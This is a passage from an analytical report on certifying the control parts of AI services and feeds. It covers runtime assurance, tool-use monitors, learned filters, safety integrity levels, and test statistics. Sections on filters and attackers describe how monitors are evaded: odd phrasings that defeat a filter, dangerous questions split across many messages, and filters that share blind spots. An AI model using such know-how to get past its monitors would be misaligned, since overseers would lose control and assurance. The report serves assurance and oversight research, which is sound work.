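| Logs | What the system showed and how the user responded | A record, which also serves as training data | Conventional code |
| Updates | Retrained models and new rules | A changed feed | Conventional code and an automated training process |

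The ranking stage uses a written formula, which a certifier can check. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that X's release of 13 August 2026 included the multipliers X actually uses, and that copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as liking it. Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, reports that the release also covers the filters for problematic content.

Changing one such multiplier can reverse the order of two posts. In an invented example, the model predicts that a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 0.1% chance of copying its link. For post B, the chances are 2% and 0.4%. If the multiplier is 1 for a like and 40 for a copied link, post A scores 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14 and post B scores 0.02 + 0.16 = 0.18, so B appears first. If an engineer halves the multiplier for copied links to 20, A scores 0.12 and B scores 0.10, so A appears first.

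A certifier can confirm who may change a multiplier and whether the system logs the change. The predictions are much harder to certify because they come from a learned model. Retraining that model on last week's user behaviour can also reorder the feed without anyone editing the code.

### Bounding a large system with a small one

Nobody can verify a whole frontier model, and verifying a large feed is hardly easier, since TikTok's algorithms contain an estimated two billion lines of code. The engineering case for certifying only part of a system comes largely from aviation.

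In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 over Arizona. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce runtime assurance. A primary controller, which may be a person, an autopilot or a neural network, does the ordinary work while a monitor checks whether the system is heading for danger. If it is, the monitor in the "simplex" version of the design hands control to a simple backup controller. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, but not the primary controller.

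The monitor must act before an accident becomes unavoidable, so it needs an exact definition of safety. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car approaching a wall. If the car is *d* metres away, travels at *v* metres per second and can brake at *a* metres per second squared, it can stop in time only if *v*² ≤ 2*ad*. A car moving at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. It is safe at 30 metres, but at 20 metres no controller can prevent the crash. The monitor must therefore apply the brakes before the distance falls below 25 metres. The calculation doesn't depend on how the driver makes decisions, so it is the same if a neural network is driving.

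This independence is the design's main attraction for AI. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety mechanism does not get harder to verify as the primary controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification whenever the primary controller changes. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a certificate that covered only the surrounding mechanism could stay valid through many replacements.

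The design also has drawbacks. Hobbs and colleagues warn that it adds parts that can fail and gives attackers more to attack, and that its guarantees no longer hold when the mathematical model doesn't match reality, for example when ice lengthens the car's stopping distance. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) kept a robot with a learned controller safe while deliberately introducing faults. They note that a simplex design can give the learned controller more freedom when engineers can certify a larger safe region for the backup. If the certified region is small, the backup takes over too often. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace advance verification of the backup with checks during operation.

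In an AI service, the limits on tool use come closest to this design. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes monitors that intercept each action an agent proposes before it takes effect. *Soteria* (2026) checks an agent's whole plan against formal rules before the agent uses any tool, then blocks violations as the plan runs. In its tests, no agent broke a rule, whichever language model it used. Agents also completed between 4.7 and 43.9 percentage points more tasks than under the best competing method, so strict limits need not make an agent less useful.

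The result applies only to the rules somebody wrote down. People had to check *Soteria*'s formal rules by hand, and the method assumes that every tool behaves as described. *Agentao* (2026), which describes another permission layer for agents, acknowledges a related limit. Once the layer has authorised a request to an outside service, it cannot guarantee what the service does next.

### ARIA's gatekeeper

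The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build a much more ambitious version of this design. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within limits that it could prove the system would respect. For an AI that balances an electricity grid, the process would have four steps:

1. Experts, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the grid, which people then audit.
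2. They write a specification, such as a ceiling on the probability that the AI's actions injure someone.
3. A frontier model searches for a proof that the grid controller meets the specification, and records it in a "proof certificate". This is a piece of mathematical evidence, unlike the formal statement that a certification body issues.
4. A small program, itself formally verified, checks the proof. If verification fails, a more cautious backup takes over.

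The AI model that searches for the proof can be enormous and untrustworthy, because the checker rejects a faulty proof. The checker, the specification and the model of the grid must be trustworthy. The specification and the grid model are hard to get right, and if the grid model is inaccurate, a blackout could still happen even though the proof is correct.

ARIA has largely given up on demonstrating the gatekeeper in this form. In late 2025 it cancelled the £18 million machine-learning part of the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had advanced faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of applications in physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, events had also disproved one of the programme's hypotheses, that companies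 might not make high-risk AI openly available. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann concludes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

The £59 million programme continues until the end of 2027 with a different aim. It funds tools that help AI write machine-checked proofs, and teams that use such proofs to secure important software. ARIA now accepts proposals continuously. In early December 2026, it had not yet announced the winners of its earlier call.

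The new aim may be more useful to a certifier than the old one. Dalrymple's favoured demonstration was a formally verified firewall, the kind of small conventional component that could guard model weights or an update channel. HACMS, an American military research programme, set a good precedent when verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart.

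### What isolation cannot contain

The Trustless Computing Association counts a part as critical, and so subject to its strictest review, if proven isolation cannot contain the part's flaws. A microkernel such as seL4 can provide that isolation.

The log entry for the student's question about a virus shows how the test works. A simple logging component might have four parts: a collector that copies each exchange, a signer that numbers the copy and signs it with a secret key, a database that stores the result, and a search page that lets staff read it. The certificate would guarantee that the log is complete and unaltered.

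The database can stay outside the critical set. An altered entry no longer matches its signature, and a deleted entry leaves a gap in the numbering, provided that an outsider keeps the latest number. The search page can also stay outside if isolation prevents it from writing to the database. The signer is critical because a flaw there could produce false entries with valid signatures. The collector is critical too, because if it skips an exchange, the signer numbers the remaining ones without a gap. The processor and the microkernel are also critical because the isolation depends on them.

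The certificate would have to cover more parts if it also guaranteed that the student's question stays private. The search page has to read the entries, so isolation cannot stop a flaw in it from leaking them. A certifier has to define exactly what the certificate guarantees before deciding which parts to examine. The association's principles cover both integrity and confidentiality, so the certifier would also have to examine such things as physical access to rooms that hold sensitive user data.

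Under this test, even a perfectly isolated filter is critical. Isolation restricts what a component can reach but does not make its permitted output correct, so the filter can still pass a dangerous request. The association's demand for public designs and expert review would then apply, but a large learned filter cannot yet meet it, and publishing the filter would help the people it is meant to stop. The association would have to change this rule or leave filters out.

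### Filters that are neural networks

An AI service has an advantage over an aircraft because its backup can be a refusal, which is simple, quick and nearly always available. Refusing carries risks, since a nurse may urgently need the answer or an agent may stop halfway through a task, but engineers can verify that a refusal happens.

The monitor is the weak part. The F-16's system could calculate whether the aircraft would hit the ground, but no formula separates a dangerous question about a virus from a student's homework. Companies therefore use a learned model as the monitor, so one unverified model checks another. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) suggests that regulators may have to accept a combination of formal monitors and statistical measures of confidence, because nobody can fully verify the inside of a language model.

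Tests of current safeguards justify caution. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The tests are useful because developers fix the weaknesses the institute reports. But Dalrymple objects that passing a test gives little assurance about inputs nobody tried, and this applies to filters as much as to the models behind them.

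Adding a second filter may help less than it seems to. If two filters each miss 10% of dangerous requests and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% get past both. If both filters were trained on similar data and miss the same requests, 10% still get through. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* warns that methods assuming independence can severely underestimate risk when an agent chains several tools together, and calculates bounds without that assumption.

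A certificate could still cover the conventional code around a filter. It could confirm that every request passes through the filter, that the service uses the approved threshold, and that a crash blocks requests instead of letting them through. These guarantees matter because staff could otherwise quietly switch off even an excellent filter for one customer. The certifier could report only test results on how well the filter classifies requests, with the date of the tests and how much effort the testers put in.

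*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar division for vehicles and drones, keeping large models out of the trusted core and independently checking their outputs wherever engineers can formally specify what is correct. Engineers can do this for much of what an agent does with files and payments, but not for most conversation.

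### Feeds in which ranking is the product

Simplex fits feeds even less well, because the ranking model is both the product and the main source of risk. A company could use a chronological feed as the backup, but nobody has shown that it is safer, and in the 2020 experiments at Meta the chronological feed contained more material from untrustworthy sources than the ranked feed did. The monitor would also need a definition of an unsafe feed, which is as politically contested as the definition of a neutral one.

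Filters around the ranking model can remove individual posts, but they do little about harms that come from a sequence. One example is the "rabbit holes" in the European Commission's case against TikTok, where a hundred videos on the same sad subject may be harmful even if each is acceptable on its own. A counter written in conventional software could limit how many such videos a teenager sees in an hour, and a certifier could verify that counter. The counter would still rely on a learned model to label the videos, and someone would have to choose the limit.

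The certifiable parts of a feed are therefore mostly the multipliers, the written filter rules, the logs and the update process. These are more relevant to capture than to the effects of the approved ranking.

### Control and oversight

The term "control subsystem" covers both control and oversight, which need different tests. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) defines control as operational measures that act before or during a system's use to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards or at the level of management and policy, and it detects failures, repairs them or creates incentives to avoid them. Access checks, filters and limits on tools are controls, whereas logs are used for oversight. Monitoring that alerts staff to unusual activity is also oversight, and it prevents harm only if staff have a control to use, such as suspending the account.

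A certifier can test a control by checking whether it stops what it should. An oversight component, such as a log, can pass every technical test and still achieve nothing if nobody reads it or if its readers cannot recognise a failure. A certificate for an oversight component therefore also has to cover the people who use the component.

Manheim and Homewood add that control needs either clearly defined limits or immediate human judgement. Where companies cannot define the limits, they often rely on human judgement, for example by asking an employee to approve an agent's riskier actions. But the approval is only a formality if the employee has no real power to disagree or no time to think.

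The classification also depends on where the system's boundary is. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. The inspector provides oversight if the system is only the machinery, but she is part of its control if the system includes her. An AI company could likewise present its output filter as part of the model or as an outside check on it. A certificate should state the boundary so that the company can't redraw it later to exclude a failure.

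### The system-safety objection

Some safety engineers reject the idea that certifying a part can make a system safe. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, who holds that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. She argues that safety emerges from technology, people and institutions as a whole, so a system can cause an accident even when every component does what its designers specified.

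Dobbe's example is a fatal 2016 crash in Florida in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing the road. American investigators found that Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a crossing truck, and that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. A certifier who checked the software against its specification might have approved it, because the fault lay partly in the specification and partly in how people used the car.

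The shutdown path of an AI service has the same weakness. Dobbe lists four conditions for effective control: a goal, the ability to act, the ability to observe, and an accurate model of the process. A technical certificate could show that the shutdown switch stops every copy of the model, which meets the second condition. It would not show whether managers have agreed when to use the switch, whether staff would notice an emergency, or whether anyone knows which hospitals depend on the service. Even if the switch works perfectly, a chief executive might also decide not to use it for fear of losing customers.

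The Trustless Computing Association's principles partly address this objection. Besides citizen oversight, they require background checks on staff and shareholders, and heavy liability for breaking procedures. These measures guard against corruption and sabotage much better than against honest misjudgement by managers with commercial targets.

The F-16 rescue shows that the objection does not defeat every certificate for a part. The collision system saved the pilot without wider reform of the air force because it measured the hazard directly and could prevent it. A component that guards model weights may come close to doing the same, since theft is a definite event. The objection is much stronger for a feed's effect on public debate, which no single component measures or controls. For the shutdown path, a certifier could partly answer the objection by recording who may order a shutdown and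 in what circumstances, and by making the company rehearse a full shutdown.

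## Setting an assurance level and showing that it is met

Once a certifier knows which component it is examining and what the certificate will guarantee, it must set an assurance level, which determines how much evidence to demand. Higher levels cost more, so it makes sense to examine the controls that protect a frontier model's weights more closely than a counter that limits sad videos in a feed. Industrial safety, aviation and computer security have used such levels for decades, though the people who defined them had conventional software in mind.

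### Safety integrity levels in industry

The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that keep machinery and industrial plants safe. Its basic unit is the safety function, such as opening a relief valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Engineers analyse the hazard, decide how far the function must reduce the risk, and give the function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. Each level limits how often the function may fail.

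| Level | Function needed at most once a year: chance of failure each time | Function needed more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A guide from the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs translates the first column into at most one dangerous failure per 10 demands for SIL 1 and one per 10,000 for SIL 4. According to a brochure from the engineering company ABB, the function must also meet limits on its architecture, including how many hardware faults it can tolerate, and engineers must have designed and built every part with methods suited to the level. A valve that has rarely failed can therefore miss its level because a single broken wire would disable it.

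For software, the development method largely takes the place of the measured rate. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) points out that software inherits a reliability target from its safety function, but the standard recommends development methods and does not require anyone to show that the software meets the target. Ladkin and Littlewood think developers should routinely demonstrate the required reliability to an assessor, but they know of very few who have.

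The grade also applies to the smallest piece of software that engineers can show to be separate from the rest. If an AI company built its update channel and usage statistics as one program, the statistics code would need the same grade as the update channel. This gives companies a reason to keep critical components small.

### Levels for aviation software and security products

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, assigns software a level based on the consequences of its failure. Each level has objectives, which are documented tasks such as tracing every piece of code to a written requirement, and an independent person must check some of them. The standard does not set a failure rate for software.

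| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | Each condition in a decision must be shown to affect the result by itself |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Every decision must go both ways |
| C | Major, with a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement must run |
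| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | No requirement |

Suppose an AI agent may open a file if the user has given permission and either the file is in the project folder or an employee has approved the request. Two tests are enough for level B, one in which the file opens and one in which it does not. Level A requires at least four, because the developer has to show that each of the three conditions can change the result while the other two stay the same.

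These measures reveal almost nothing about a neural network, because its software runs nearly the same lines of code for every input. A single request might exercise all of them without testing the numbers that determine the answer. Tracing is just as difficult. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that certification requires developers to trace what software does to documented requirements, but a trained model learns statistical patterns that nobody wrote down.

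Security products have a third scale, the evaluation assurance levels (EAL) of the Common Criteria. The developer first writes a "security target", which states what the product protects, against whom and under what assumptions. A laboratory then examines the product at one of seven levels.

| Level | Main evidence | Attacker the product should resist |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 to EAL3 | Tests against a description of the functions, then increasing detail about the design and the developer's working practices | Basic |
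| EAL4 | A detailed design and access to the source code | Somewhat better than basic |
| EAL5 | A design in structured, partly formal notation | Moderate |
| EAL6 | A formal model of the security rules and a more rigorous design | Highly capable |
| EAL7 | A formal design, with proofs that it matches the specification | Highly capable |

A high assurance level means that the laboratory examined the developer's claim thoroughly, but the claim itself may be weak. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received EAL4 in 2002 under a security target that assumed well-managed users without hostile intentions. The certificate was valid, but it gave little assurance about systems connected to the internet. An AI company could likewise earn a high level for a filter by assuming that nobody would try to evade it.

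A certificate for a control subsystem would need to combine elements of each scale. The consequences of failure should determine the grade, as in aviation, and the certificate should specify the attacker that the subsystem is meant to resist, as in the Common Criteria. A laboratory typically has a few people and a few months, so it would have difficulty imitating the Trustless Computing Association's attacker, who has tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to spend. The certificate could also state a failure rate for random faults, if the certifier could measure it.

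### How far clean tests can go

Suppose a filter fails on a fraction *p* of requests, *p* stays constant, and the result of each request is independent of the others. The chance that *n* tests in a row all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a clean run, the tester wants to know how large *p* could be before such a run would have been a piece of luck with only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/*n*. If exactly one test fails, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

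To show that a filter fails on fewer than one request in a million, a tester needs about three million tests without a failure. If the service handles a billion requests a day, a filter that only just meets this standard still fails a thousand times daily.

Ladkin and Littlewood apply the same rule to the safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that rarely has to act, SIL 1 requires 30 failure-free demands and SIL 4 requires 30,000, which is often feasible. For a function that runs continuously, SIL 1 requires 300,000 failure-free hours, or 34 years on one machine. SIL 4 allows fewer than 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, so it requires 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years.

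Running many copies of a system at once shortens a reliability test, but the test may still take too long. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a flight system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. A test that ended at the first failure would take more than a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000.

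They also examined whether developers could extrapolate from the bugs they had already fixed. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

An AI service that handles a billion requests a day receives three million in just over four minutes. Judging the results is harder, because the calculation assumes that the tester notices every failure. If a person needs 30 seconds to judge each answer, three million answers take 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. An AI judge is much faster, but if it misses half the failures at random, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles. If it makes the same mistakes as the filter, the tester may record no failures however often the filter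 fails.

Dangerous requests are also rare in ordinary traffic. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous and the certifier wants to show that the filter misses fewer than one in 1,000 of those, it needs 3,000 dangerous requests and would have to search 30 million ordinary requests to find them. At a billion requests a day, a filter that missed one in 1,000 dangerous requests would miss 100 a day, or about four an hour. The lowest industrial grade for continuous use allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. The comparison is a little unfair, since most missed requests would probably lead to no harm, but it suggests that a certifier could not apply the industrial table to filters unchanged.

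Testing is more practical for components that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testers can measure even very high reliability if the system handles few inputs in normal use and each test is quick. The shutdown path of an AI service comes close to meeting these conditions. If a rehearsal takes ten minutes, 3,000 rehearsals take three weeks, and completing them without a failure would support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The certifier would still have to show that the rehearsals resemble a real emergency, when the network may be overloaded and the person in charge may be asleep.

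Reliability engineers disagree about how useful it is to quantify software reliability. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* concludes that the levels anyone can justify scientifically are relatively modest. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, and a developer who only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. A certifier could take both views into account by requiring measured rates for components such as the shutdown path and accepting other evidence for the rest.

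### Attackers and changing use

The 3/*n* rule does not cover inputs that differ from the tests. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that future inputs must follow the same distribution as past ones, not just a similar one. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches the software into a maintenance mode. The records of normal use never include that combination, so they show no failures. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces it, the software stops performing its normal function, even though the customer's inputs otherwise match the old ones. A malicious insider who knew the combination could disable the software almost continually.

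Anyone trying to get past an AI filter is looking for such a combination. Suppose one request in 100 million uses an odd phrasing that always defeats the filter. Three million random tests would have a 97% chance of missing it. But once someone posts the phrasing online, 10,000 people might send it in a day, and the filter would fail every time. The failure rate measured in the tests was correct only while nobody knew the phrasing.

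The simple calculation also requires each request to be independent of earlier ones, but a user can spread a dangerous question over twenty harmless-looking messages. The tester would then have to count the whole conversation as one trial. Ladkin and Littlewood describe the same problem with operating systems, where everything that happens between start-up and shutdown forms one long input that is very unlikely to recur exactly.

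Use also changes without malice, such as when a company launches its service in a new country or an election campaign changes what people post in a feed. If the company replaces the filter, the old version's clean run does not count as a test of the new one.

Hired attackers can supply some of the missing evidence, but not a failure rate. A certifier might report that six specialists with full access to the filter's design spent 500 hours looking for a general way past it and found none. This would be some evidence of how much effort an attacker would need. The Common Criteria similarly rate attacks by the time, skill, inside knowledge and equipment they require.

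### Proof, redundancy and assurance cases

A mathematical proof covers every input, including those an attacker hasn't thought of yet. For example, a proof that an agent cannot write outside an approved folder holds whatever instructions the agent receives. As with ARIA's gatekeeper, the specification or the proof checker could still be wrong, but testing another billion ordinary requests would do little to reduce that doubt.

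Separately written programs can fail on the same inputs, just as learned filters can. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can justify assuming that their failures are independent at the very high reliability levels where that assumption matters. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers each write a program to the same specification and ran a million tests on each version. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain, partly because people make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

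Engineers can combine two components more soundly if one is complex and the other is simple enough that it could be perfect. Suppose a learned monitor misses one dangerous action in 1,000, and engineers think there is a 1% chance that a small, formally verified rule contains any fault. Either component can block a dangerous action, so the pair fails only if the monitor misses the action and the rule has a fault. Whether the rule has a fault does not depend on which action comes next, so engineers can reasonably multiply the two numbers to get at most one failure in 100,000 dangerous actions.

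The 1% in this calculation is a judgement that no test can confirm directly. The result also changes if an attacker can always fool the monitor. The monitor's chance of failing then rises from one in 1,000 to a certainty, and the overall chance of failure becomes the 1% chance that the rule is faulty. Nearly all the protection against attackers therefore comes from the simple rule.

An assurance case combines such different kinds of evidence. It is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer starts with one claim, divides it into smaller ones, and attaches evidence to each. For the log of an AI service, the main claim might be that the log contains every exchange, unaltered. It would depend on several smaller claims:

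- every route to the model passes through the collector, which a review of the network could support;
- the signer numbers and signs each entry correctly, which a proof could support;
- nobody outside a named group can reach the signing key, which attack tests and staff records could support;
- an outsider regularly receives the latest entry number, which that outsider can confirm.

A critic can then challenge a particular step, for example by finding a maintenance route that bypasses the collector. A pass mark alone would hide such weaknesses. Ladkin and Littlewood want any safety case that relies on statistics to document why the mathematics applies, including evidence that the tester detected every failure.

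Assurance cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but in 2009 the inquiry by Charles Haddon-Cave found that it had been prepared carelessly by people who assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A competent reading of the case should have revealed the danger. A certifier therefore needs reviewers whose job is to try to prove the argument wrong. Researchers have proposed separate assurance levels for audits of whole AI companies, where similar problems arise.

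### Standards for machine learning

Standards bodies have made progress on describing the problem, but they have published few requirements that a certifier could apply to a learned component. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), technical report TR 5469, offers guidance for three situations: AI is part of a safety function, a conventional safety function guards equipment that AI controls, or engineers use AI to develop a safety function. A follow-up, TS 22440, is meant to add requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards institute, states that engineers should use TS 22440 with existing safety standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* project entry lists the third part of TS 22440, a set of examples, as a committee draft whose comment period closed in April 2026.

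Individual industries are working on their own versions. ISO (2024) published a specification for AI in road vehicles, PAS 8800, which builds on the existing car safety standard. In aviation, a joint committee of standards bodies has worked since 2019 on a guideline for equipment that contains machine learning. In August 2025, SAE International (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026, while its European partner EUROCAE lists a target of 31 December 2026. The EU's aviation regulator proposed its first AI rules in November 2025. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the rules cover systems that assist people or work with them, and that a second proposal will adapt them to particular areas of aviation.

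The delays matter most under the EU's AI Act, because a company that follows a "harmonised" standard can presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the European Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023. The standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. Partly for that reason, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws.

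The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, appeared in October 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that it covers quality management and that companies that follow it can presume they meet Article 17 of the act. Following the standard shows that a company has orderly procedures, but the standard does not set a level for how well a filter must work.

The gap is wider for frontier AI and feeds. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models. It points companies to a code of practice, which does not give them the legal presumption of conformity that harmonised standards do. The largest feeds are outside the high-risk class, so the standards now in preparation are not written for them either. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)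 also complained that the standards bodies do not work openly enough.

Security standards are somewhat further ahead. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* describes EN 304 223, which sets minimum measures against threats such as poisoned training data and hidden instructions in the text a model reads. The standards body ETSI released the standard in December 2025, while it was still developing the method for assessing whether a product conforms.

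One certification company has not waited. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, present a catalogue that TÜV AUSTRIA and its scientific partners have developed since 2019. It covers secure software development, the performance of the model, and ethics and data privacy. The method for testing performance comes from Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, and has three steps:

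1. The developer describes the application so precisely that an outsider could draw random examples from it.
2. A risk analysis sets the minimum performance.
3. The tester draws fresh examples after training has finished and checks whether the model reaches that minimum.

Nessler and colleagues compare an untested model to a knife that cuts broccoli but fails on one variety of apple. They reject fixed test sets for certification because knowledge of a commercially important test will eventually leak into training. Schweighofer and colleagues report that such leakage was a common pitfall in practice, along with poorly defined applications, neglected biases and failure to monitor changes in use.

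The method would suit a learned filter in some respects. A certifier could define the application as all requests to a service in the past month, draw a random sample from the logs and have people judge it. That would give a reliable estimate of the failure rate for ordinary use, but the estimate would soon be out of date and would not cover attackers. Nessler and colleagues treat logging and defences against malicious attacks as secondary to statistical performance, but both are central to a control subsystem.

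Outsiders also cannot inspect the full scheme. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) notes that the catalogue behind an earlier TÜV AUSTRIA white paper was not public, so other auditors could not use it directly, and that the first version concentrated on low-risk applications. TÜV AUSTRIA (2025) promotes the newer framework as a basis for transparent certification in medicine, industry and transport, and it sells such certificates. Rival governments would probably want to see every test criterion before relying on one.

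*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, finds that government guidance has improved but cannot by itself meet the strict requirements of safety-critical systems. Existing methods may be adequate for some kinds of machine learning, but perhaps not for generative AI. The committee wants manufacturers to demonstrate that a system is safe before it is widely used, and an independent body to investigate incidents. It also suggests that experts regularly change and randomise the test scenarios so that developers cannot prepare a system for particular cases.

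### The "unsafe by design" objection

Some critics think better standards would not help. In AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the system-safety researcher Roel Dobbe calls a safe frontier model an oxymoron. He argues that software becomes unsafe when it is so complex that nobody understands what it should and should not do, because then nobody can vouch for its quality. This is true of a general-purpose model by design, since its makers want it to handle tasks they have not foreseen. On this view, a certificate would be worse than useless, because it would help companies keep their products secret without giving them any reason to address harms that arise in use.

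The article compares AI testing with a food scandal. When tests at the Peanut Corporation of America found salmonella, its chief executive had staff retest until a result came back negative. Nine people died, although a certification system was in place. Repeated testing can also let unsafe software pass. If an unsafe filter has a 5% chance of passing each test by luck, a company that can take the test 14 times has a 51% chance of at least one pass. This is a reason for certifiers of any product to draw the samples themselves and publish every attempt.

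The argument about specifications is harder to answer, because certifying that a model never gives dangerous help requires defining "dangerous" for every possible conversation. A short list of forbidden topics would block legitimate questions from nurses and students, and a list with exceptions would again require judgement. Dobbe is largely right about whole general-purpose models. A certifier can report how a model did in particular tests, but it has no complete specification to certify the model against.

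By contrast, a bounded controller around the model can have a short specification. For example, it can prohibit an agent from sending money to an account outside an approved list without listing everything the agent should do. This is the second situation in ISO/IEC's report, in which a conventional safety function guards equipment that AI controls. Runtime assurance is based on the same idea. The table applies this reasoning to parts of an AI service, with invented figures.

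| Component | Claim that a certifier could grade | Suitable evidence | What the claim leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log signer | Every entry that reaches it gets the next number and a valid signature | Proof and code review | Exchanges that never reach the signer |
| Limits on tools | No agent writes outside approved folders | Proof, and tests of each tool | Damage inside the approved folders |
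| Shutdown path | An authorised order stops every copy within a minute | Thousands of timed rehearsals | Whether anyone gives the order |
| Learned filter in ordinary use | It misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests in last month's traffic | Random samples that people have judged | New uses and deliberate attacks |
| Learned filter under attack | A named team found no general way past it in 500 hours | A full report of the team's attempts | More skilled or more patient attackers |

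Only the first three claims resemble an engineering specification. The two about the filter are dated test results, so a certifier that gave all five claims the same grade would mislead its readers.

The reply works least well for a service that only answers questions, since no simple rule can recognise a dangerous answer. A company could simplify part of the problem by changing the service, for example by removing detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses from its public model and offering a second model with that knowledge only to laboratories it has vetted. A certifier could then give a high grade to the access check, which has a short specification. The certifier would still need separate evidence that the public model lacked the knowledge. Students with legitimate questions would also get worse answers.

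## Reviewing source code and updates: TikTok in the United States

A reviewer can read every line of a component as small as a log signer, but in the United States TikTok has opened the code of a whole feed to outside reviewers. Analysts from the software company Oracle began reading it in early 2023 at a guarded centre in Maryland, and Oracle also runs the cloud that hosts the American feed. Oracle has probably come closer than any other outsider to controlling the inner workings of a large feed. The arrangement has a narrower aim than a general certificate: to stop the Chinese government from using ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, to obtain Americans' data or secretly shape what they watch.

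### A rejected agreement and a forced sale

In 2022 TikTok set up a subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security (USDS), to run the sensitive parts of its American business. That August, after about 20 drafts, it sent the government what it regarded as a nearly final security agreement. Officials decided the agreement left too much risk, and in April 2024 Congress ordered ByteDance to sell the American app or see it banned. TikTok sued. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024) contains the sworn statements in which the two sides argued about how well outsiders can control a feed by reviewing its code.

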